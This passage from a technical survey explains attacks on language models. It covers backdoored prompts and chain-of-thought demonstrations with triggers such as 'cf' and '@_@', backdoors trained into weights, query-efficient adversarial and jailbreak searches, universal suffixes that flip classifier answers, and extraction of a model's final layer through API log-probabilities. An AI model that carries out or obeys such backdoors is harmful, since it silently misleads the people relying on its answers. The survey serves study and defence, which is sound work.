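| OPT-2.7B | 90.01 | 91.60 | 1.32 | 94.50 |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.16 | 91.27 | 2.64 | 99.78 |

The prompt contributes between 93 and 98 points here. Unlike TrojLLM's results on the same dataset, this is clear evidence of a Trojan in the prompt. The attack also worked on much larger models, with an ASR of 98.24% and an ACC of 93.36% on OPT-66B, and an ASR of 86.58% and an ACC of 94.51% on Falcon-180B.

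The attack depends heavily on where the trigger is placed. On OPT-6.7B, the ASR was 99.78% with the trigger at the end of the examples and the new review, 36.19% with it at the beginning, and 19.80% with it at a random position. This is probably because a trigger at the end comes immediately before "It was" and the label. The examples then repeat the same sequence of words several times, always followed by a negative word, and the model only has to continue the pattern. A rare word, "mn", was also a weaker trigger than the sentence, with ASRs between 23% and 85% on the OPT models.

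A second version of ICLAttack changes the template and leaves the reviews alone. Some negative examples end in "This sentence was" instead of "It was", and so does the template around the new review. On SST-2, this had an ASR between 81% and 100%, depending on the model. The user's text contains no trigger in this version, so the attacker has to switch the template for each review they want to misclassify, and someone with that much control over a running service could just change the answer. The version with a trigger sentence is more useful to an attacker who has to give the prompt to someone else.

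Most of these models were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues ran one summarization test on GPT-4 and report an ASR of 92.67%. But they also altered the answers in the examples and added a biased instruction, so the test doesn't show that correctly labelled examples alone would be enough to attack a chat model.

### Poisoned reasoning

ICLAttack always targets the same answer, which the model can copy from the prompt. In arithmetic, the right answer changes with each question, and so does a wrong answer based on it. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks prompts that use chain-of-thought demonstrations, in which each example shows the steps that lead to its answer.

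One of their examples asks how many cars are in a car park if there are three and two more arrive. The clean version works out that 3 + 2 = 5. The poisoned version adds a trigger to the end of the question and one more step to the solution, 5 × 2.1 = 10.5, and gives 10.5 as the answer. In symbols, a demonstration with the question $q$, steps $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and answer $a$ changes as follows:

$$[\,q,\; x_1, \dots, x_m,\; a\,] \;\longrightarrow\; [\,q \oplus t,\; x_1, \dots, x_m,\; x^*,\; \tilde{a}\,]$$

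where $t$ is the trigger, $x^*$ the extra step and $\tilde{a}$ the wrong answer. The trigger was either "@_@" or an unusual phrase such as "In arcane parlance". To get the phrases, Xiang and colleagues asked a language model for a few rare words that would not change the answers if they stood at the end of the questions.

The results below are for "@_@" on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. ASR counts responses that carry out the extra step, even if the rest of the calculation is wrong. ACC and ASR are percentages.

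| Model | Poisoned examples | ACC, clean prompt | ACC, poisoned prompt | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8 of 8 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 6 of 8 | 49.6 | 45.8 | 65.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4 of 8 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 of 8 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 97.0 |

GPT-4 gave exactly 2.1 times the right answer on 89.0% of the triggered problems. This is close to the 88.5% expected if the attack and the model's ordinary mistakes were independent (0.970 × 0.912 = 0.885).

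The extra step is essential. When Xiang and colleagues poisoned the questions and answers but left that step out, the ASR on GPT-4 was 4.8%, and it did not exceed 18.3% on any of their six datasets. A line that multiplies by 2.1 gives the model a rule it can apply to new numbers. Without that line, an answer of 10.5 after a calculation that ends in 5 looks like an error.

Xiang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible in most cases, but there are large exceptions. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 30.5% with a phrase as the trigger, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH, a set of harder problems, fell from 59.6% to 42.6% with "@_@". A developer who compared these prompts with clean ones would probably reject them. The trigger's position also matters. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the ASR on GPT-4 was only 10% when the trigger was at the start of the new question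 and 6% when it was in the middle.

They also conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible, because GPT-4 had both the highest accuracy and the highest average ASR. Four models are not many to base a trend on, although GPT-4 also needed fewer poisoned examples than GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The stronger model is better at picking up a rule from a few examples, which is normally what the developer wants.

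The multiplication by 2.1 appears in the model's written solution, so anyone who reads it can spot the attack, but a program that extracts only the final number will not. Some models now reason before answering without being shown how, and prompts for them include worked examples less often, so a developer has less reason to adopt a BadChain prompt today than in 2024.

### Backdoor instructions

If a model follows instructions well, the attacker can state the backdoor rule in the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, used a prompt with an ordinary classification task, four clean examples and one added instruction to give a target label to any sentence containing the word "cf". The table gives the results, in per cent, on 800 sentences from SST-2, with "negative" as the target label.

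| Model | ACC, clean prompt | ACC, with the instruction | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 78.5 | 82.5 | 96.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 72.6 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Mixtral | 88.7 | 92.7 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.9 | 91.0 | 99.6 |

Zhang and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for ASR, which implies that they count sentences that were already negative. The effect is still large. In the worst case, Mistral, the labels of at least 79% of the positive sentences must have changed to "negative".

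The trigger can also be a sentence's structure or its topic. In a second version, the instruction applies to any sentence that starts with a conjunction such as "when" or "if", and the attacker rephrases the input to fit. This version had an ASR of 98.4% on GPT-4, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.0% to 89.5%, probably in part because some ordinary reviews also start that way. In a third version, the instruction tells the model to identify a news item's topic and then judge its tone, but to label every item about world affairs negative. On GPT-4, this version had an ASR of 97.0% and an ACC of 95.7%, compared with an ACC of 98.3% for a clean prompt.

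Triggers of this last kind fail if the model can't recognise them. When the trigger was "any legitimate text message", the ASR on GPT-4 was 58.5%, barely above the 50% baseline. When it was "any spam message", the ASR was 96.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' difficulty with detecting spam.

The method also extends to arithmetic. When instructed to give a fixed number as the answer to any GSM8K problem containing "cf", GPT-4 did so on 94.0% of problems with the trigger and solved 95.5% of those without it. Mixtral gave the fixed number on only 8.5% of problems with the trigger.

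The victim of this attack is the person who uses the prompt without knowing what it contains. It is arguably not an attack on the model, which obeys the instruction as its developers trained it to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to resist such instructions would make it less useful, because legitimate prompts rely on the same ability. In BadChain and ICLAttack the model has to infer the rule, but a good in-context learner should do that too.

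The two groups disagree about whether poisoned instructions or poisoned examples work better. Zhang and colleagues tried poisoned examples without a backdoor instruction and measured ASRs between 39.5% and 53.0% on SST-2, the range expected from a trigger with no effect. They conclude that instructions are more effective. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, where a backdoor instruction had an ASR of 42.13% and ICLAttack 96.81%. Both results make sense because each group tested under conditions that suited its own method. Zhang and colleagues poisoned two of four examples and used a rare word at the beginning of the text, and ICLAttack's own tests show that rare words and early positions both weaken the effect. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-Neo, which continues text and was not trained to follow instructions.

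Combining the methods can weaken the attack. On a dataset of product reviews, adding two poisoned examples (out of eight) to a prompt with a backdoor instruction reduced the ASR on GPT-3.5 from 99.2% to 47.8%. Zhang and colleagues expected an improvement and do not explain the drop.

### Backdoors trained into the weights

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, also attack models that learn from examples in a prompt, but they leave the prompt to the user and alter the weights. Their attacker is a model provider who doesn't know how customers will word their prompts. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, minimising

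$$L(\hat{\theta}) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert_2$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights and $\hat{\theta}$ the altered ones. The first term teaches the model to give the correct label to clean examples and the target label to triggered ones. The second keeps the weights close to where they started, so that the model still performs other tasks.

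The resulting backdoor survives a change of prompt. Kandpal and colleagues trained it into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using one style of prompt for sentiment classification, then tested twelve others. The ASR was above 90% with all twelve. Prompts with higher accuracy also tended to have a higher ASR, so a developer who tries several prompts and keeps the best will probably strengthen the backdoor. If the Trojan were in the prompt instead of the model, switching to another prompt would remove it.

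Altering the weights also affects other tasks. After Kandpal and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor in GPT-J, its German-to-English translation score fell from about 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A poisoned prompt in one application doesn't affect other applications, because each has its own prompt.

Removing a backdoor from the weights requires access to them. For a 2.7-billion-parameter model, further training on ordinary books reduced the ASR from 97% to 6%, its level before the attack, and as few as 500 training steps were enough. Training on Wikipedia articles reduced it only to 37%. A customer with only query access could try to counter the backdoor through the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that putting the trigger into correctly labeled demonstrations lowered the ASR substantially, because the examples then showed that the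 trigger was unrelated to the label. This is ICLAttack in reverse, but it works only if the customer already knows the trigger.

Some attacks use prompts only to help poison a model's weights. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe LLMBkd, in which the attacker prompts one language model to rewrite training texts in a particular style and then fine-tunes another model on them, so that the style becomes the trigger. Because the Trojan is in the second model's weights, replacing a prompt won't remove it.

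### Getting someone to adopt the prompt

Writing a Trojan by hand takes far fewer queries than searching for one. Xiang and colleagues show that 20 test problems are enough to choose how many examples to poison. Trying every number from one to eight on 20 problems, with and without the trigger, takes 320 queries, compared with an estimated 12 million for a full TrojLLM search. However, the search produces a less obvious Trojan, because the purpose of a backdoor instruction is written in plain English.

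This advantage matters little if the victim never sees the prompt. OpenAI lets people build and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, people had created more than three million by early 2024. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that such platforms usually hide the instructions from the assistant's users to protect the developer's work, and that this also makes a backdoor hard to find from outside. Those users can't inspect a poisoned prompt any more than they could inspect poisoned weights. The platform can still read the prompt, so the company that hosts the assistant has to inspect it.

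Besides the prompt-sharing websites that TrojLLM relies on, Xiang and colleagues mention that Trojans could come from people who sell prompt-writing services or from attackers who intercept a prompt on its way to the model. Coding agents may offer another route, since many of them read instruction files stored with a project's code, and programmers copy such files from one another.

Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that runs a spam filter on a language model. The attacker writes the examples, and customers can only submit messages. This scenario is plausible if the attacker is an employee or contractor whose work others will check. If the company itself is the attacker, it doesn't need a Trojan, because it could let chosen messages through with one line of ordinary code and its customers would be no better able to notice.

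Once the poisoned prompt is in place, the attacker still has to get the trigger into reviews that other people write, unless the trigger is the subject of the text. For example, if the prompt makes the model classify every review of a horror film as favourable, it will affect ordinary visitors' reviews without anyone adding a word to them. This kind of trigger is more likely to be discovered, because the site's developer may well have horror reviews in the test data.

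All these results come from demonstrations. They measure what a model does once somebody has adopted a poisoned prompt, but do not measure how often that happens. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a real deployment by testing the published instructions of an existing GPT called All-around Writer. They added an instruction not to respond to any text containing "cf" and asked for summaries of 200 conversations. The ASR was 85%, and the ordinary summaries' score on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words with a reference summary, hardly changed, from 0.374 to 0.372. They ran the test privately and did not publish any poisoned GPT.

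## Search methods that learn from a model's answers

An attacker who plants a rule in a prompt chooses the trigger in advance. An attacker who can change only the input usually starts with a text that fails and has to improve it query by query. The simplest way to do this is hill climbing: make a small change, send the new text to the model, and keep the change only if the model has become less confident in the correct label. If $C(y \mid x)$ is the confidence in the correct label $y$ for the text $x$, and $x'$ is the changed version of the current text $x_t$, then

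$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } C(y \mid x') < C(y \mid x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rejected changes use up queries too, so how the attacker picks $x'$ affects how many queries the attack needs. If the interface returns no probabilities, the attacker also needs a substitute for $C$.

TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK use hill climbing, replacing one word at a time and starting with the words whose deletion lowers the model's confidence most. Ranking the words in a ten-word sentence takes 11 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. Trying 40 replacements in each of three positions takes up to 120 more, but the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so most of these queries are unnecessary if an early replacement works.

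This greedy approach can miss changes that work only together. Suppose one replacement raises the confidence in the correct label from 0.90 to 0.92, a second raises it to 0.91, and the two together lower it to 0.40. A greedy search rejects each one and never tries the pair.

### A trained attacker

TextFooler uses the same synonyms for every victim model, no matter how many texts it has already attacked. *RL-ATTACK* describes an attacker that learns which replacements work on a particular victim. The attacker is a copy of BERT that proposes a new token for each position in a text. Training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, in a layer near the output.

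During training, the program picks random positions in a text $x$, draws replacements from the attacker's distribution $A_\theta$, and sends the result $x'$ to the victim. The reward is

$$r = \alpha\,\big[C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(x, x')$$

where sim is the similarity of the two texts according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. If the confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.30, the similarity is 0.80 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.71.

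As in TrojLLM's search, the gradients come only from the attacker's own network. For a batch of $b$ texts, the program moves the attacker's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla R \approx \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i \sum_{j \in S_i} \nabla \log A_\theta(t_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of changed positions in text $i$ and $t_{ij}$ the token drawn for position $j$. This is a policy gradient. Any positive reward makes the drawn tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

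Unlike TrojLLM's search method, this one doesn't compare each reward with the batch average. If similarity had a large weight, almost every reward would be positive, and training would reinforce even replacements that made the victim more confident. The final setting, $\alpha = 1$, avoids this by giving similarity no weight.

When the trained attacker gets a new text, it ranks the words as TextFooler does and targets the top three, instead of picking positions at random as it did in training. It then tries up to 40 proposals per position and keeps those that lower the model's confidence most, until the label changes or the queries run out.

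The main test was natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks targeted BERT classifiers and changed only the second sentence. Each cell shows the accuracy after the attack, in per cent, followed by the average number of queries per text.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
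| Trained attacker | 2.03 / 13 | 0.90 / 15 | 0.80 / 16 |
| Same attacker, untrained | 5.73 / 18 | 3.00 / 14 | 2.10 / 32 |
| TextFooler | 4.00 / 60 | 9.60 / 78 | 8.3 / 86 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73 / 16 | 7.90 / 19 | 7.00 / 24 |
| Four attacks that see only labels | 1.30 / 1,000 | 2.90 / 1,000 | 1.70 / 1,000 |

The trained attacker reduces the target model's accuracy to about 2% or less with fewer than 20 queries. The untrained version, which runs the same greedy search with BERT's ordinary proposals, reduces it to less than 6%, so training accounts for only one to four percentage points of the drop.

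The label-only attacks waste fewer of their 1,000 queries than it might appear. According to *Confidence Elicitation*, they usually start by changing many words at once until the label flips, then use the remaining queries to undo unnecessary changes. A shared first stage probably determines whether the attack succeeds, while the later queries improve the text. That would explain why all four attacks leave the model with exactly the same accuracy on each dataset.

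It is also unclear how many of the trained attacker's successes are real mistakes by the classifier. In one printed example, replacing a full stop with the letter "g", so that a sentence ends in "peopleg", changed BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral", although the correct answer plainly stayed the same. But replacing "man" with "woman" can change the correct answer, and none of the paper's four measures would reveal it. The edited texts' average similarity to the originals was between 0.65 and 0.73. *Confidence Elicitation* required its attacks to stay above the equivalent of about 0.88 on the same scale, so the average edit here would have failed that requirement.

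### Queries missing from the count

The figures of 13 to 16 queries leave out training. *RL-ATTACK* justifies this on the grounds that the attacker trains against cheap offline models. If training takes $T$ queries and the attacker then attacks $n$ texts with $q$ queries each, the average cost per text is

$$q + \frac{T}{n}$$

The paper gives no $T$ for language inference. In a second experiment, on generated text, the attacker trained on 16,776 prompts, which would take about 33,600 queries if it read the confidence before and after each change. If training on SNLI took as many queries, the attacker would use fewer queries in total than TextFooler only after attacking about 710 texts, and fewer than its untrained version only after about 6,700. On matched MNLI, it would always use more queries in total than the untrained version, which needs one fewer per text, but training still improves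 the success rate.

The researchers also compared 99 training configurations on those prompts but found none that was consistently best. If each configuration had a full training run, the comparison took more than three million queries.

None of this matters much to an attacker who has the victim model on their own computer, but such an attacker also has its gradients and little reason to limit queries. A low query count is valuable against a paid service, but that service would also have to answer the training queries unless the attacker trained on a surrogate model. In the experiment on generated text, the attacker trained on a surrogate, an open safety classifier called Llama Guard 4. The table gives the percentage of responses that an automated judge still rated safe, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. PAIR is an established baseline.

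| Victim model | Judge | Trained | Untrained | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Llama Guard 4 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 97.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | OpenAI Moderation | 81.0 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI Moderation | 42.0 | 61.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI Moderation | 84.0 | 84.4 | 97.0 |

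The trained attacker beats PAIR in four of the six settings. On GPT-5.4-mini, the newest of the three models, which attack does better depends on the judge.

Query counts that leave out failed attempts can also be misleading. *Confidence Elicitation* compares its own attack with SSPAttack, a label-only method, on SST-2 with Llama 3 (8B). The new attack had a success rate of 19.73%, against 9.73% for SSPAttack. Its successful attempts averaged 25.6 queries, against 83 for SSPAttack, but over all attempts it averaged 21.8 queries per review, against 11.1. Dividing the averages over all attempts by the success rates gives about 110 queries per success for the new attack and 114 for SSPAttack, so the new attack finds about twice as many adversarial examples but needs almost as many queries for each.

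### Asking the model to compare two inputs

All of these searches need a way to measure progress. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works when the interface returns only text. The attacker asks the victim model which of two inputs is closer to the attacker's goal.

Suppose a publicist wants to change the label that a language model, used as a sentiment classifier, gives a hostile review. The publicist replaces one word with a near-synonym, but the model labels both versions "negative", so the labels don't show which version is closer to changing the result. The publicist then shows the model both versions and asks which sounds more favourable. If the model picks the new one, the publicist keeps it and tries another word. From time to time, the publicist submits the current version for ordinary classification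 to see whether the label has changed.

In the earlier example with three adjectives and 50 possible replacements for each, finding the best word for one position takes 50 comparisons, with the winner of each compared against the next candidate. The whole review therefore takes 150 comparisons, the same as the number of queries needed with probabilities. The saving depends on the model answering consistently. As with PromptAttack, the film site's template interferes with these comparisons, so the publicist needs their own access to the same model. The search can also drift towards texts that really are more favourable.

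Zhang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on images. They first asked for a confidence score from 1 to 100, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements didn't change the score. Asking the model to compare two images worked better. Because the model is open, the researchers could check its answers against its internal scores. They found that it wrongly chose the new image only when the two images' scores were nearly equal. More often it rejected a real improvement, which wastes a query but does no other harm.

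Stated confidence can still be useful. In *Confidence Elicitation*, the model guesses the label up to 20 times and rates each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". The method combines the ratings into one number, which can take many more values than a single answer. In one example, a review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the estimated probability of "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label. These increases gave the search a usable signal, although the first replacement also removed the reviewer's praise.

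### Whether larger models are more exposed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger, better calibrated models are more vulnerable to comparison search because their answers guide the search better. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The table shows the percentage of 57 images for which the attack made each model deny that the image contained its actual subject, using at most 1,000 queries per image. The last column gives the percentage when this kind of search could read the model's log-probabilities.

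| Model | Comparisons | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | not available |

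Only the Qwen models show a clear rise with size. The two Llama models differ by a single image. Among the Claude models, the small Haiku was the easiest to mislead. GPT-5 mini resisted better than the older GPT-4o mini.

The last column suggests a narrower explanation for the Qwen results, which is that greater size made the model's comparisons more useful to the attacker without making it worse at classifying images. The smallest Qwen was very easy to mislead once the attacker could read its probabilities, but it resisted comparison search because it always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order. The 72-billion-parameter model was somewhat harder to mislead using probabilities but much better at comparing images.

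The Llama results don't fit this explanation well, because the attack using comparisons did better than the one using real probabilities on the larger model. A search with better information should not do worse, so the log-probability attack may have been poorly suited to that model. Targeted attacks, which try to make the model identify one particular wrong object, fit the explanation better. They failed on all the Qwen and Llama models when the search used comparisons, but some succeeded when it used log-probabilities.

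The effect of model size on prompt injection is also unclear. Comparison search raised the success rate from 23.2% to 75.0% on GPT-4o and from 32.1% to 87.5% on GPT-4o mini, so the smaller model was more exposed. Of the two Claude models, the larger was more exposed, with success rates of 62.5% for Sonnet 3.7 and 55.4% for Haiku 3.5. The researchers had given GPT-4o mini and Haiku extra defensive instructions, which makes comparisons by size unreliable. They also report success rates of 40% to 100% for getting six models to produce content they normally refuse to produce.

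The results do show that text alone can guide a search. In the prompt-injection tests on GPT-4o, search guided by comparisons did almost as well as search guided by log-probabilities (75.0% against 76.8%). For images, though, attacks prepared on surrogate models, without any guidance from the victim model, beat comparison search on nine of the ten models.

### One suffix for many documents

Typed decision models are a new kind of model that takes a text and a question with fixed answer options, and returns only a probability for each option. These probabilities make search easier. The first such model on the market was TypeSafe's Jev, which answers in about 0.3 seconds. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) searched for short suffixes that would change Jev's correct "yes" to "no" when added to a text.

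The attack uses an evolutionary search. In each round, the program makes 64 new suffixes by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing words and by combining two good suffixes. It queries Jev with each new suffix and keeps the best 16 of the old and new ones. Keeping 16 instead of one gives the search a chance to find changes that only work together. Identical requests return slightly different probabilities, so the program checks each apparent success with three more queries.

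In a small comparison on three emails, with 1,500 queries per email, searches that used feedback did much better than random changes without it. The random changes never raised the probability of "no" above 0.07. Hill climbing changed the model's answer to "no" on one email and reached 0.25 and 0.26 on the others. The evolutionary search changed the answer on the same email and reached 0.48 on both of the others, where 0.5 was needed to change the answer.

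Liu and colleagues ran larger tests on nine datasets with questions such as whether a news item is about sport. They attacked only texts that Jev had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. A separate search for each text, using up to 2,000 queries, flipped Jev's answer on 58 of 180 texts (32%). For 50 of those 58, the attack worked again in at least six of ten new queries. To find a universal suffix, the program scored each candidate by its average effect on ten texts. The resulting suffixes, one per dataset, flipped the answer on 114 of 264 new texts (43%).

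The universal suffixes did better partly because their searches had a larger query budget. A universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten texts each, using up to 50,000 queries, whereas a search for a single text had 2,000. The nine universal searches cost about $27, or $3 each, and the 180 individual ones about $25, or 14 cents each. A universal suffix needs no further queries once found, so it becomes cheaper than individual searches after about 22 texts.

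Jev's low price makes these query budgets possible. Two thousand queries cost about 10 cents, compared with $34 for GPT-6 Astra at the 1.7 cents per query estimated earlier. Other attacks on typed decision models use their queries differently. In *JevBreak* (2026), a language model writes suffixes tailored to each record, with a limit of 256 calls. *JevAdvBench* (2026) also uses a language model to propose most of its changes, and reports a total of just over a million search queries for twelve methods. *VisualJevBench* (2026) extends both individual and universal search to images.

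Some suffixes also worked on questions they had not been optimised for. Across all 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset, the average success rate was 18%. One suffix, found on full-length scientific papers, flipped the answers for 90% to 100% of the texts in five other datasets, but for only 50% of new papers from its own. All nine tasks were yes-or-no questions and all the attacks aimed for "no", so a suffix that generally favours "no" could transfer whatever the subject.

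Liu and colleagues banned suffixes from using words related to each question's subject, so that a suffix could not change the correct answer. They left film reviews out of their totals because almost any added remark can change a review's tone, so no such ban would work. The ban is a stronger safeguard than a similarity score, but it doesn't transfer to the sentiment tasks that most of this literature uses.

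The suffixes don't seem to work as instructions. Ordinary prompt injections, including direct requests for the wrong answer, changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests. The successful suffixes mostly resemble garbled questions about whether the negative answer is accurate. When the researchers retested these suffixes on new texts, they flipped the answer for 46% of the texts, but for none when the words in the suffixes were shuffled. Adding a warning to the developer's question against following instructions in the text raised the success rate to 59%, apparently because the warning contained words that completed the pattern in some suffixes.

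## Copying a model through its answers

The attacks described so far try to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker can also use queries to take information out of a model. In the notation $f(x) = r(M_\theta(s, x))$, there are four things worth taking:

- The model's behaviour, $f$. The attacker trains another model to give similar answers.
- Its parameters, or at least some of the weights in $\theta$.
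- Its system prompt, $s$.
- Its training data, meaning passages of the text from which the model learned $\theta$.

Researchers call the first two model extraction or model stealing. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims, high accuracy and high fidelity. A copy has high accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and high fidelity if it gives the same output as the original on every input. They aim for high fidelity, but only for the model's last layer.

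### Why the scores reveal the hidden size

At the end of its computation, a language model has turned the prompt $p$ into a hidden vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

The hidden size $h$ is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size $l$. For example, the smallest of the original Llama models has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

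Here is a toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions. The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $g = (1, 2)$ | Prompt 2, $g = (3, 1)$ | Prompt 3, $g = (2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| terrible | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| good | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| film | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| the | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

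In every row, the score for prompt 3 is the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. The scores for a fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, because they depend on only two hidden numbers. For example, if "great" scored 4 and "terrible" scored 1 for that prompt, the other scores would have to be 5, 9 and 3. Only two columns are independent however many prompts the attacker tries, so the hidden size must be 2.

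The number of independent columns in a matrix is its rank. If $Q$ contains the scores for $n$ prompts and $H$ their hidden vectors, then $Q = WH$, and so

$$\text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The two are equal if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, which normally happens once $n$ reaches $h$. Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues calculate the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and count those before a sharp drop. On five of six open models, the result was within one of the true hidden size. On GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768, the result was 757, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

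The same calculation recovers $W$, but only up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$, because

$$W\,g(p) = (WG)\,(G^{-1}g(p))$$

In the toy model, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first number in each hidden vector would leave every score unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version is the real one.

### Five OpenAI models

Commercial interfaces did not return raw scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token $R$ that was most likely without any bias. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

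$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query therefore yields four scores relative to $R$. To find the hidden size, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than $h$ tokens on slightly more than $h$ prompts, which takes about $h^2/4$ queries. Recovering the whole layer requires scores for every token in the vocabulary, which takes about $hl/4$ queries. For a model with a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, finding the size takes about one million queries and recovering the layer takes about 26 million.

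With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

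OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. According to the paper's text, the full-layer attack also worked on all five models, but the results table lists it as not carried out on the last three, to protect their weights. The evidence for full recovery therefore covers only ada and babbage. After the recovered matrices were aligned as closely as possible with the real ones, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In tests on open models, a random matrix had an error of about 0.02.

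Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected almost 6,000 sets of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. But they estimated the hidden size at 4,096, because they reasoned that corrupted outputs could only raise the count and that hidden sizes are usually powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and some Llama models use 5,120 or 6,656. Their guess that the model has about seven billion active parameters depends on this estimate.

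Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that customers could use a model's scores to check whether a provider had replaced the model without telling anyone. The set of scores that a model can produce is a kind of signature. In their tests, an output from one saved version of a small open model did not fit the signatures of the versions saved just before and after it. If the scores change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably changed only a hidden prompt or some of the earlier layers.

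### How the providers responded

The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their companion post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how customers could combine logit bias with log-probabilities in one query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its interface was not vulnerable.

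The attack is still possible under this restriction, but it needs more queries. With a logit bias alone, the best method Carlini and colleagues found needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack in their paper, but some customers use it to block unwanted words or control the format of a reply.

The attack recovers a small part of the model. In the smallest Llama, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million, about 2% of the total. The method relies on that layer being a plain matrix multiplication, so it doesn't work on the earlier layers, which contain nonlinear steps. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although it might help with other attacks.

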